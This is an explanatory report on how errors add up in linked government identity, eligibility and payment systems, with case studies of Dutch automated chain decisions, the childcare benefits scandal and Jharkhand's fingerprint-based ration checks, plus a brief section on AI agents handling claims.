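# Compounding errors in linked identity, eligibility and payment systems, and what they imply for AI agents

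## How identity, eligibility and payment systems are linked, and how errors add up

Governments provide pensions, family allowances, food aid and unemployment benefit through separate databases and decision systems. One agency keeps the identity register, another holds tax records, a third applies the benefit rules, and a bank or shop hands over the money or food. These are called linked systems, or a chain, because one system's output is another's input. A wrong income figure at a tax office can therefore lead a benefit office to stop a payment months later, even though its staff never saw the original entry. Chains have failed in this way in several countries, and AI systems have begun to carry some of the information from one system to the next.

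### One claim, link by link

Suppose a part-time cleaner with one child applies for a monthly allowance for families on low incomes. To prove who she is, she gives an identity number, shows a document or scans a fingerprint, and the agency checks this against an identity register. People without papers may get no further. Bolivia's universal pension for the elderly had a very simple eligibility rule, yet in 2001 it reached only 70% of old people, and 37% of those in the poorest fifth of the population. In the World Bank book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022) attribute the gap to missing identity documents, lack of information and distance from the pay points. Coverage rose to 90% after the country worked on these obstacles.

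The agency then looks up the cleaner's address and household in the population register and her earnings in the tax authority's files. This requires record matching, also called entity resolution, which means deciding whether entries in different databases concern the same person. If every register holds the same national number, matching is a simple lookup. If not, software compares names, birth dates and addresses and accepts a pair that is similar enough. If it wrongly treats two people's records as one person's, which is called a false match, a stranger's income may be added to the cleaner's record.

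A source record is the original entry, such as an address, an income or a death, that later systems copy or consult. An error in it can go unnoticed for decades. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) bases state pensions on contribution records administered by the tax authority, HMRC. From 1978 to 2010, Home Responsibilities Protection reduced the number of contribution years that people caring for others at home needed for a full pension, but some people's records lack the years of protection they earned. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), these gaps account for £6 of every £10 that pensioners lose through errors in their contribution records.

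Once the agency has the facts, it applies the eligibility rule. For the cleaner, this may be as simple as checking whether her income is below a threshold, her child is under a certain age and she lives in the country. If her award also qualifies her for free school meals or a rent subsidy, the next agency uses the award as an input. An automated chain decision is one that software makes using another agency's data and that a further agency then uses in its own decision.

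Checks continue after approval. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes how American households on food assistance (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, SNAP) must re-certify every 6 to 12 months, with an interview each time. Linked systems can repeat the comparison far more often because nobody has to fill in a form. The last link is payment, where a bank must recognise the cleaner's account or a shopkeeper must confirm her identity again. Grosh and colleagues find much the same sequence in most social protection programmes, from outreach and registration to payment and exit, and note that an error at any step affects the steps after it.

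### Why governments link their records

Linking these systems means people have fewer forms to fill in. France's family benefits fund is automating the retrieval of claimants' incomes from administrative records and aims to have a single application form for all 19 of its benefits by 2027. *Modernising Access to Social Protection*, an OECD report by Adams, describes many such projects. Linked income data also let an agency adjust a benefit soon after a person's earnings change, which makes overpayments and underpayments less frequent.

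For claimants, the strongest argument for linking systems is automatic enrolment, because it reaches people who would not apply. Norway pays child benefit automatically to eligible parents after a birth in a Norwegian hospital. Parents in Estonia receive an offer of family benefits in their online account within a week of the child's entry in the population register. Close to half of Canada's new old-age pensioners receive their pension without applying, since the government already holds their age and tax data, and estimated take-up of the pension is 96.8%. The rest must still apply because the government's data on them are insufficient. Automatic enrolment works best for people whose records are complete. Adams reports that Chile's social registry under-represents undocumented migrants, who typically have no national identification number, and people in very remote places such as islands.

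Governments also link records to find payments they should not have made. Fifteen US federal agencies estimated that they made about $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, according to *Payment Integrity* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Improper payments are those that were not due or were in the wrong amount, and most of the total was overpayment. In Great Britain, DWP estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion in the financial year ending 2026, or 3.2% of its benefit spending. Undeclared earnings, partners and savings made up over 60% of the fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Tax and bank records can reveal some of this even if the claimant does not report it. They help less with self-employment, the source of most of the undeclared earnings, because no employer files a payroll return.

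### Wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion

Wrongful exclusion is when an entitled person is refused a benefit or loses it, and wrongful inclusion is when someone who is not entitled receives it. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) describes managing the trade-off between these two errors as the core design issue in setting identity requirements.

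The trade-off arises because most checks can be made stricter or looser, and reducing one kind of error this way increases the other. Suppose the cleaner's surname is spelled slightly differently in the tax file and the identity register. A matching rule that requires identical spelling will reject her. A looser rule will accept her, but also some impostors whom the stricter rule would have rejected. Better source records can reduce both kinds of error. Muralidharan and colleagues observe that corrupt middlemen can increase both, by adding invented names to the rolls and taking a cut from real recipients.

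In programmes with a fixed budget, the two errors can even rise and fall together. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* considers a programme too small to serve all the poor, where removing a recipient who is not poor frees money for a poor household. The argument counts any unserved poor person as excluded, not only those refused a legal entitlement. It holds only if the agency spends the savings on people in need. Where the law entitles everyone who meets the conditions, a stricter check creates no extra places.

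Brookings' *Bureaucratic solutions to problems of targeting social assistance* argues that bureaucrats who fear being accused of fraud concentrate on avoiding wrongful inclusion and tolerate high rates of wrongful exclusion. Official statistics also capture wrongful exclusion less fully than overpayment. DWP estimates underpayments at 0.4% of spending, an eighth of the overpayment rate, but that figure covers only mistakes by the department and other public bodies, and an audit of existing awards misses people who never received one. Daw and colleagues note that formal quality control for food assistance in the United States concentrates on payment errors and does not measure how many otherwise eligible households fail to complete the process.

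### Five checks at one percent each

Suppose that an entitled person must pass n checks, and that check number i wrongly fails an entitled person with probability eᵢ. The chance of passing that check is 1 − eᵢ. Errors are independent if somebody who fails one check is no more likely than anybody else to fail another. In that case the chance of passing every check is the product of the separate chances, and the chance of at least one wrongful failure is

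P = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

With five checks that each have a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With ten checks it is 9.6%, and with twenty it is 18%. Each agency observes only its own 1% rate, so none of them sees the combined figure.

*Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's study of a federal programme in Oakland, California, applies the same multiplication to government policy. It treats a policy as a series of points at which somebody must give clearance, and shows that the chance of success falls sharply as the number of points grows, even under near-optimal conditions. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examines the model, after an earlier critic had relaxed its assumption that the clearances are independent of one another.

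That assumption often fails in benefit chains. A misspelt name in the identity register can prevent a match with the tax file, the bank account and the address, so that one person fails at several links for a single reason. Errors can also persist, because a worn fingerprint or a wrong date of birth is still there next month. The table shows what happens to one million entitled people over twelve monthly rounds of five checks, each with an error rate of 1%. It assumes that a person who fails a check loses that month's payment and that nobody corrects any errors during the year.

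| Pattern of errors | Fail in one month | Fail at least once in a year | Payments lost per person affected | Payments lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh errors every month, independent across checks | 4.9% | 45% | 1.3 on average | 588,000 |
| Same people every month, errors independent across checks | 4.9% | 4.9% | 12 | 588,000 |
| Same people every month and at every check | 1% | 1% | 12 | 120,000 |

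When errors fall at random each month, nearly half of all recipients lose something over the year, usually a single payment, which a household without savings may be unable to absorb. When the same 4.9% fail every month, the total loss is identical, but it falls entirely on about 49,000 people, who go the whole year without the benefit. A finance ministry that counts only missed payments would see no difference between these two situations.

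When the errors at every check fall on the same people, the fewest people are wrongly rejected, but each of them is in the worst position. The 10,000 people affected each fail all five checks. If one of them persuades the tax authority to amend its file, the other four checks still reject the claim. Correction at source would help, which means repairing the source record and every decision that relied on it, not only the last decision. These people are also hard to notice, because a system that serves 99% of its recipients without trouble appears to work well to its central administrators.

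Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this concentration as a ratio. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if failures were independent, which is the product of the separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means that failures fall on the same people more often than chance would predict. If five independent checks each failed 1% of people, one person in ten billion would be expected to fail all five. If the same 1% fail every check, the ratio is 100 million.

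Their main example is hiring, where an applicant needs only one employer to say yes, so the harm comes from correlated rejections. The cleaner, however, needs to pass every check, so for a single benefit correlation reduces the number of people who lose out. Across several benefits, correlation does harm again, as it does in hiring. Somebody wrongly refused food aid might still live on a disability pension, unless both programmes consult the same registry. In a review of integrated registries, DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, warns of the risk that a household that one scheme would have missed and another caught becomes "all in" or "all out". It also warns that a centralised registry can spread errors across programmes with a common entry point.

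How much it matters that errors fall repeatedly on the same people is partly a moral question. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out the philosopher Kathleen Creel's argument that people whom a shared system excludes everywhere could reasonably reject it, provided that a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to others. In benefits systems, a separate route for people with defective records more plausibly meets that condition than loosening every check, which would let more ineligible people receive benefits.

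### When most of the people flagged are entitled

A check can be accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, if 20,000 of 1,000,000 recipients (2%) are not entitled, a data-matching check that flags 90% of them and 2% of the other recipients will flag 18,000 people correctly and 19,600 wrongly.

- Ineligible and flagged: 90% of 20,000 = 18,000
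- Entitled and flagged: 2% of 980,000 = 19,600
- Flagged in total: 37,600, of whom 52% are entitled

The check classifies 97.8% of all recipients correctly, but it flags more entitled people than ineligible ones because the base rate, the share of recipients who are ineligible, is low. Entitled recipients outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among the entitled produces more flags than a high detection rate among the ineligible.

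The share of flagged people who are actually entitled depends heavily on how many people in the group are ineligible. In DWP's latest sample, 7.0% of Universal Credit reviews found a claimant who did not meet the conditions. If 7% of a group were ineligible, 23% of the people flagged by the same hypothetical check would be entitled. If only 0.5% were ineligible, 82% of those flagged would be entitled. An agency therefore cannot move a check from a high-risk group to the general population and expect the same share of flags to be correct.

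Repeating the check makes this worse. Suppose the agency removes the 18,000 ineligible people it found, restores the entitled ones, and runs the check again before anyone else becomes ineligible. Only 2,000 ineligible recipients are left, and the second run flags at most 1,800 of them if it detects the same share as before. It also flags another 19,600 entitled people, who now make up 92% of the list. What the agency does with a flag then matters more than the accuracy of the check. If a flag opens an inquiry, it takes staff time and causes the recipient some worry. If it stops the payment, over half of those cut off in the first run, and nearly all in the second, lose money they are entitled to.

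### How many people are without the benefit at one time

Error rates describe a flow: so many wrongful exclusions a month. The hardship at any given moment depends also on how long each one lasts. In a steady state,

people wrongly excluded now = wrongful exclusions per month × average months to correction

If an agency wrongly cuts off 10,000 people a month and correction takes three months on average, 30,000 people are without their benefit at any time. This follows from Little's law in queueing theory. Cutting the correction time to one month would reduce that number as much as preventing two thirds of the errors, and may be much easier.

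The average time without the benefit must include people who never complain. Suppose 9,000 of each month's 10,000 get the error corrected after one month, while the other 1,000 give up and stay out for 21 months, until the next full review. The average is still three months, but 21,000 of the 30,000 people without the benefit at any time are the ones who gave up. An agency that looks only at resolved complaints would report a one-month delay and miss the people who gave up. How long people go without the benefit depends largely on contestability, their practical ability to learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it corrected in time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) argues that a "high-risk" label passed between departments weakens this ability, because people fear that a challenge will bring further scrutiny.

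The correction time also varies, because people seeking corrections compete for the same staff. Daw and colleagues studied Missouri's food-assistance call centres, where applicants had to complete an interview by telephone. Some plaintiffs in a court case, *Holmes v. Knodell*, had called ten to twenty times without getting through. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and nearly half of all denials were procedural, mostly for missed interviews rather than because the household was found ineligible. Applicants for food aid have nowhere else to go, so they call again, and the backlog generates new calls. Daw and colleagues show that the usual staffing formula, Erlang-A, recommends too few staff because it assumes that callers who hang up are gone for good. In the equation above, a rise in wrongful exclusions therefore also lengthens the time to correction, and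 the number of people without benefits grows faster than the number of errors.

### Missing answers and mass updates

Checks do not always return a yes or a no. The server may be down, the scanner may fail to read a finger, or the search may find no record. The default on failure determines whether the payment continues or stops when a check fails or gets no answer. Someone has to choose this default, and the choice can matter as much as the accuracy of the check.

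Suppose each of the five checks gives no answer in 1% of cases, in addition to a wrong answer in 1%. If payments continue when there is no answer, 4.9% of entitled people still fail in a month. If payments stop, each check fails 2% of them and the total rises to 9.6%. For a single check on the million recipients above, stopping payments when there is no answer cuts off 9,800 entitled people, while continuing them pays at most 200 ineligible people whom the check might have found. By this count, continuing is much better as long as missing answers are accidental. Dishonest claimants or shopkeepers could learn to cause them, so an agency may want to limit how many months in a row a payment can continue unverified.

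With a manual override, the system still stops by default when an automated check rejects someone, but staff can pay or serve that person anyway. Muralidharan and colleagues contrast two Indian states that introduced biometric identification for benefits. Andhra Pradesh provided ample overrides and spread the change over several years, and recipients came to no harm. Jharkhand made the change within months and had no effective override, and many entitled people lost their rations. The states ran different programmes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the override, but it shows that biometric identification need not exclude people on that scale.

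Batch action, which applies one rule or update to everyone at once, can create errors faster than an office can correct them. A caseworker makes mistakes one file at a time, but faulty software can repeat the same mistake overnight in every file the rule fits. Suppose an office can correct 15,000 cases a month and normally receives 10,000. If a new rule wrongly cuts off 100,000 people in one run, the office will need 20 months to clear the backlog with its spare capacity of 5,000 cases a month, even if the agency withdraws the rule the next day.

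The same property can work in recipients' favour. In *Barry v. Lyon*, an earlier American case that Daw and colleagues cite, an automated match had added a condition for food assistance that federal law did not contain, and the remedy was to remove the match. An agency can also reinstate everyone a rule affected in one run, without waiting for 100,000 separate complaints, if it has kept a record of who they were. Otherwise it has to find them again one by one.

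### AI agents and orchestration

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take a series of actions, such as querying databases, towards a goal. An agent handling the cleaner's claim might search the population register, request her earnings, compare both with the rules of the allowance and draft a decision. Orchestration means that the agent chooses which systems to call and in what order, and passes results between them. In conventional software, programmers fix that sequence in advance, so an auditor can list the checks and estimate an error rate for each. An agent may put one claimant through four checks and another through seven, and each time it selects a record or copies a figure, it adds a step with its own error rate.

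Agents could also reduce some error rates. When a search finds nothing, fixed software returns a failure, but an agent can try another spelling of the name or look up a former address. Their effect on the correlation between errors at different links is harder to predict. If several agencies build their agents on the same language model, its mistakes may fall on the same people at several links. In experiments on ordinary prediction systems, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made failures more alike, but sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task. An agency would have to count how often the same people fail at several links to know whether its errors are correlated.

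## The Netherlands: decisions built on another agency's decision

Dutch agencies have been making automated chain decisions for almost fifty years. The first came when the government set up a vehicle registry to automate the motor vehicle tax, and agencies have added registers and connections ever since. By 2018 employers, the tax administration and the Employee Insurance Agency were exchanging about 20 billion items of data a year, which enabled the state to redistribute €156 billion. That year the lawyer Marlies van Eck completed a doctoral thesis at Tilburg University on how such decisions affect citizens' legal protection. *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection* (Van Eck, 2019) summarises the thesis in English.

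### Five elements of a chain decision

Van Eck's definition has two conditions beyond the use of one agency's data and the effect on another's decision. First, an expert system, meaning software that applies the law as explicit rules written by people, must make the decision without direct human involvement. Second, the decision must be a formal one under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act. This matters in practice because, in Dutch law, only a formal decision gives a citizen access to the administrative court.

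She split the process into five elements and compared each with four principles of good administration: fairness, carefulness (which includes proportionality), the right of defence, and equality.

| Element | What happens | What Van Eck found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collecting information | The agency gathers data, largely from other organisations | Fair and careful, but agencies overlook relevant circumstances that their databases do not hold |
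| 2. Applying programmed rules | Software applies the law as programmers have translated it | Neither citizens nor judges can inspect the rules (first weak link) |
| 3. Deciding | The software produces a decision in an individual case | Proportionate for child benefit, less so for tax |
| 4. Receiving objections | The citizen objects, complains or goes to court | A civil servant nearly always looks at the case |
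| 5. Passing the decision on | Another agency uses the decision in its own | An objection cannot undo every consequence (second weak link) |

The findings come from field research into two processes. At the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), which pays child benefit, software alone handled 77% of applications. Once the SVB had granted the benefit, software also made nearly all decisions about it until the child turned 18. At the tax administration, 90% of income tax assessments were fully automated. The software set aside unusual returns as "hard cases", but staff worked through only some of them, selected mostly for fraud risk. An unusual return that did not look fraudulent might therefore never reach a person.

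The SVB did not give Van Eck its programmed rules. She examined some of the tax administration's rules, but could not audit them against her four principles in the form they were in. When somebody questions a result, she expects staff to reconstruct that one case, which may satisfy the person who asked but can leave a faulty rule in place for everybody else. State secretary Knops (2018), answering MPs' questions about the thesis, agreed that chain decisions are complex and depend on expertise from several disciplines. He wrote that the government certainly did not intend citizens to suffer from its choice to use computers.

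### From child benefit to child budget

Some parents can receive a supplement to child benefit called the child budget (*kindgebonden budget*). A different agency, the Benefits Office of the tax administration, pays it, and the first condition is that the parent receives child benefit. Whenever the SVB wrongly refuses a family child benefit, the Benefits Office therefore refuses the child budget too, so the two errors are completely dependent.

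Suppose the SVB refuses a mother because of a mistake about where her child lives. She objects, loses, goes to court and wins. Dutch law now treats the refusal as if it had never existed, and the SVB can easily pay the missing months. But the Benefits Office still has its own refusal on file, based on the data it had at the time. If the mother did not object to that refusal too, the deadline may have passed while she was disputing the SVB's decision.

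Van Eck found that linked computer systems make it hard for the second agency to act on the new legal position. Agencies can hold back from revising earlier decisions because they fear unforeseen consequences in their own IT systems. The correction then stops at the first agency, and the family receives child benefit but not the child budget that depends on it. Her study was qualitative and covered two processes, so it explains how this happens without measuring how many families it affects.

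### Data a parent can dispute and data an agency must use

Parents who apply for child benefit can dispute the data before the SVB decides on their application. After a first child is born, the municipality shares the registered details with the SVB, which sends the parents a link to an application form based on those details. If a detail is wrong, the parents can change it or explain the problem on the form, and a member of staff investigates. The SVB's telephone teams can also correct some errors during a call.

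The official income figure (*authentiek inkomensgegeven*) leaves less room for this. Employers report wages to the tax administration, which works out each person's annual income and enters it in a national income database. The law prescribes when other agencies must use that figure. Employees who do not have to file a tax return play no part in the process and receive no formal decision about the figure. They can contest it only once another agency has used it in a decision. They may therefore first learn of a mistake from that agency's letter giving them a lower allowance.

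People who do file a return can check the data first and then have six weeks to object to the assessment. Tax law also offers some later routes, but Van Eck describes them as not very easy to understand, and nobody at the tax administration can solve the problem immediately by telephone.

A figure that is correct for tax purposes can still cause harm when another agency reuses it, because tax law sometimes deliberately simplifies the facts, for example by counting only the situation on one reference date. That may be sensible for the tax itself, but the other agency's decision then rests on the same simplification. According to Van Eck, small mismatches between reality, data and law multiply in this way, and no agency systematically weighs their combined effect on one person.

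In *No Taxation Without Automation*, Van Eck proposes that agencies should not pass a decision on until the citizen has had a chance to discuss it, and that the time limit for objections should be extended from six weeks to six months. She would also give civil servants a "Kafka button", a manual override that takes a case out of automated handling, and would oblige agencies in a chain to correct data and decisions afterwards. Under the first proposal, holding back every new income figure would also delay increases for people whose earnings have fallen. An agency could limit the delay by holding back only the decisions that would take something away.

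### The civil registry and the "digital cage"

Dutch municipalities keep the civil registry, which records where people live and with whom. Van Eck told Radboud Recharge, an online magazine of Radboud University, that a single change in the registry reaches all affiliated agencies within 24 hours. *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018) examines the system that distributes this data as a case of administrative exclusion, in which the design of information systems keeps people from services and rights.

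One of their stories is about Esther, whose work often takes her abroad. *The Digital Cage* (Widlak, 2018), a lecture on the two researchers' book on the subject, describes her as a model citizen who loses almost everything, "from her parking permit to her voting rights", because she is away too much.

The losses start with the municipality, which decides only whether a person still lives there under the registration rules. Under those rules, people who expect to spend at least two thirds of a year abroad must deregister. Once the municipality records a departure, the registry forwards the change to other offices, which must use registry data and so do not investigate for themselves. An office that issues parking permits to residents finds that Esther is no longer a resident and withdraws her permit. Other offices apply their own rules to the same entry, and each may be acting correctly.

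Each office, however, records only its own decision, so none has a list of everything Esther has lost. If she complains about the permit, the parking staff can refer her to the registry, whose staff can reply that they followed the registration rules and that permits are somebody else's responsibility. According to Widlak, this happens because the government does not know who uses the data and so cannot tell what an error in the registry will cause. Van Eck observed the same at the agencies she studied, where employees each had a specialised task and did not oversee the whole process. Even when the effects of a chain decision became visible, the agency that had made it did not regard them as its responsibility.

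Correcting the entry at source may not help somebody like Esther, because it may be right under the registration rules. She needs the parking office to have the power to let a frequent traveller with a home in the street keep her permit. For others, the entry itself is the problem. The National Ombudsman's report *Een mens leeft een systeem niet* (2016) covers people who have somewhere to live but cannot register there, people who live nowhere, and people at risk of being removed from the register.

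The term "digital cage" has since come to cover any algorithm or information system that creates its own reality by formalising the world. In *Dismantling Digital Cages*, Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe (2022) used observations and interviews at a consortium of public organisations to study how such systems arise. They found that designers often focused on the technology, neglected the values and legal norms behind it, and treated design as a one-off series of steps. The organisations often overlooked remedies that involved changing procedures and responsibilities rather than software.

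### How suspicion spread in the childcare benefits scandal

In the examples so far, linked systems passed on facts such as an address or an income, but in the childcare benefits scandal they also passed on suspicions of fraud. Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle up later, so they can owe a lot of money if the tax administration decides they were not entitled to it. For several years the tax administration ran an anti-fraud policy based on a risk-detection algorithm. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, reports that the administration wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds.

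Officials could suspect a family because they suspected somebody else. In one early case, which the National Ombudsman investigated in 2017, they suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefit of 232 families who used it.

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, lists the signs by which officials now recognise that the tax administration was biased against a parent:

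- It stopped the benefit without an individual assessment.
- It demanded too wide a range of documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It did not ask for missing information when the parent's papers were incomplete.
- It refused or reduced the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

All five made people lose money over a suspicion or a missing answer, without establishing the facts. If a parent could not produce the right invoices quickly enough, the tax administration demanded repayment of the whole benefit almost at once. Van Eck told Radboud Recharge that officials could stop thousands of people's benefits "with a few clicks of a button" and no insight into the consequences. She recalled that, during her own research, people assumed the system was right if it had detected a problem.

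Until early 2020, tax administration staff also recorded possible fraud in a shared database, the Fraud Signalling Facility, which held the names of some 270,000 people. Colleagues who found a name there could treat the person as a fraud risk in unrelated matters, for instance by refusing a payment plan or help with restructuring debts. A parent could lose the benefit, have to repay several years of it, and then be refused instalments. In 2022 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over the database.

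A suspicion is harder to remove from linked systems than a wrong address, which a citizen can ask the municipality to correct in the source record. An entry on a risk list was not a formal decision, so people could not challenge it in the administrative court, and most did not know they were listed. Winning an objection about one year's benefit therefore did not clear a parent of suspicion in the next decision.

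### Redress

*Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), the state secretary's progress report on compensation, gives the official figures. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000. The formula adds 25% to the amount the parent lost, for material damage, and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. The average award was €40,418, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000.

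The redress operation also made errors. It gave parents a quick first test and later a full assessment, which used more information and allowed time for the parent's own account. About 14,740 parents, a third of those now recognised, failed the first test and were recognised only after the full assessment.

In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute is largely about letters that the tax administration had sent before it stopped a benefit. Officials who could not show that such letters had gone out might conclude that the administration had stopped the benefit without an individual assessment. The Ministerie van Financiën calls the article incorrect and incomplete, because the dispatch records show that a standard letter went out but not whether or how the parent replied. The ministry also refuses to reassess anybody,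 because it promised recognised parents that they would not have to pay the money back. The figure of 43,753 therefore counts people recognised under deliberately generous rules, and nobody can say how many would have failed a stricter test.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further damage, such as lost income or the loss of a house. Parents had filed over 20,000 such claims by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000 in total. It aims to compensate everybody by the end of 2027. SGH, a foundation that runs one of the main routes to compensation, had about 7,250 open requests in July. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that SGH was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675. At the September pace, the requests open in July would take about two years to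 complete.

In November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, widening the group of people with a claim. On 3 December the MPs Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

For parents who have moved abroad, compensation for the Dutch government's mistakes can lead to a new chain decision. The Dutch tax administration has agreed not to count the compensation as taxable wealth. Other countries have made no such agreement, and the ministry does not consider one feasible. A redress team currently supports about 1,700 parents in 45 countries, and some of them may lose local benefits because the compensation appears in their records as income or savings.

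## Jharkhand, India: fingerprint checks for food rations

India's Public Distribution System provides cheap or free grain to about 800 million people through more than half a million ration shops. Each household has a ration card listing its members. When Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, reformed its ration shops in 2016, most cardholders could buy 5 kg of rice or wheat per person a month at 80 to 90% below the market price. The discount gives the dealers who run the shops a reason to sell the grain elsewhere. In 2011–12, an estimated 44% of the grain the government sent out in Jharkhand never reached households, a loss known as leakage.

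To reduce it, the state put fingerprint scanners in the shops and later used their records to decide how much grain to send. Unlike in the Dutch cases, where one agency's mistake reached another agency, a failed check in Jharkhand could affect the same shop again by reducing the grain that arrived there the next month.

### From a fingerprint to next month's grain

A household first had to link its ration card to Aadhaar, India's 12-digit identity number, which is tied to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. At least one person on the card needed an Aadhaar number, and an official had to enter it in the ration database at a special camp or local government office. Ration dealers could not do this, so a family that arrived at the shop with an unlinked card had to go elsewhere to link it.

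At the shop, the dealer typed the card number into a machine, which listed only the members with a linked Aadhaar number. The customer put a finger on the scanner, and the machine compared the print with the central Aadhaar database. After three failed attempts, the customer could ask for a one-time password by text message, but rural Jharkhand had only 40 telephone connections per 100 people. So by default, a household that failed the check got no grain. About 15% of the shops had offline machines, which stored the fingerprint without checking it on the spot.

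The dealer entered the quantity sold, and the machine printed a receipt and read the details aloud in Hindi. Customers often told Muralidharan and colleagues that they had received no receipt or heard nothing (dealers could turn the volume down). The state still used the resulting digital ledger as its record of what each household had collected. At first it kept sending every shop enough grain for all its cardholders. From July 2017 it began "reconciliation", which meant deducting from each shop's deliveries the stock the dealer should still have had according to the ledger.

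### The effects of the fingerprint checks alone

Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received the machines. The rollout began in August 2016 in 87 sub-districts and in April and May 2017 in the other 45. The sample represented 15.1 million people in 17 of the state's 24 districts. The researchers surveyed 3,840 beneficiaries over several rounds and compared the grain they reported receiving with government records of the grain sent. They needed the survey because spending can fall either when dealers steal less or when fewer families get food.

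In the areas that did not yet have fingerprint machines, leakage was about 20% in early 2017, and 15% of households received nothing in any given month. At most 3% of the ration cards belonged to "ghosts", people who do not exist. Fingerprint checks could in principle stop dealers from claiming grain on those cards, but most of the missing grain was meant for real families. Only 1% of those who never collected any told the researchers they had not tried because they did not need it.

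The checks did not reduce leakage. They also did not change the average household's rations much, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.3% of the value sent to a gain of 3.9%. They raised the monthly cost of collecting rations, in fares and lost time, by 17%, from Rs. 41 to about Rs. 48. Wasted trips to the shop doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month.

Some households lost their entire ration, which the average does not show. The share of households receiving nothing in a month rose by 2.4 percentage points, or nearly 300,000 people if the districts outside the experiment were affected in the same way. The 2.4-point estimate is statistically weak, significant only at the 10% level, but results for the 23% of households whose cards had no Aadhaar link at the start make it more credible. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, and they lost grain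 worth Rs. 49 a month on average. Ten points among 23% of households is 2.3 points overall, almost the whole increase.

These households were also poorer and less educated than the others. The same families failed month after month because their cards stayed unlinked until somebody entered the missing number. The state had linked over 99% of cards by May 2018, so many of these families lost food because the checks began before officials had finished the linking. Poor mobile coverage, which many critics expected to be the main problem, made no measurable difference.

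### How often fingerprints fail

A person's fingerprint may not match even if their card is linked. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) covers authentication attempts for 3.77 million ration cards in that southern state in the first half of December 2017. Authentication failed for 94,030 cards, or 2.5%, and the rate was above 5% in two districts. About 92% of the failures were biometric mismatches, meaning the scanned print did not match the one on file. Other causes included invalid Aadhaar numbers and missing biometric data.

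A mismatch can result from dirt on the finger or the scanner, a poor image or a badly placed finger. The error messages did not show which of these was the cause, so customers could not tell whether to wash their hands or try another finger. Singh and Chhatre recommend clearer messages and a compulsory test to find which of each person's fingers scans best.

If failures were random each month, a monthly rate of 2.5% would affect 26% of cardholders at least once in a year. A two-week sample cannot show whether failures were random or kept affecting the same people. Worn fingerprints, which are common among manual workers and old people, would make repeated failure more likely.

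### When the ledger determined the supply

Reconciliation cut off far more people than the fingerprint checks had. Suppose a shop's customers collect 85% of the grain each month while the state keeps sending 100%. After eight months, the ledger shows a surplus of 120% of a month's supply. The state then sends nothing in the first month, since the dealer should be able to serve everybody from stock. It sends 65% in the second month and 85% from the third. A dealer who kept the surplus can still serve his customers, but if he has sold it, they get nothing in the first month.

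Jharkhand counted the surplus from the day each shop received its machine, so shops in the early areas had to account for eleven months of grain and those in the late areas for only two. The table compares what happened in the early and late areas.

| | Early areas (11 months of records) | Late areas (2 months of records) |
|---|---|---|
| Undistributed grain on the ledger, per shop | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
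| Fall in value of grain sent, first month | 37% | 19% |
| Share of that fall that came out of households' rations | 34% | 22% |
| Fall in value of grain sent, four-month average | 17% | 9% |
| Share of that fall that came out of households' rations | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in share of people receiving nothing, first month | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Government spending on grain fell, and most of the first month's saving came from reduced leakage. But an additional 1.2 to 1.7 million people received nothing in July 2017. The range reflects uncertainty about when districts outside the experiment got their machines. Including those excluded by the fingerprint checks, 1.5 to 2 million people lost access to their rations at some point. Dealers and cardholders complained, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months.

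Reconciliation also meant that dealers would lose grain if they helped people whose fingerprints did not work. The economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi describe Olasi, a widow living alone who cannot pass the check, perhaps because her fingerprints are rough. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway, an informal manual override that did not reduce his supply because nobody compared the ledger with the deliveries. Under reconciliation, rice that he gave her without a fingerprint would stay on the ledger as stock, and the state would deduct it from his next delivery, leaving him short of grain for his other customers.

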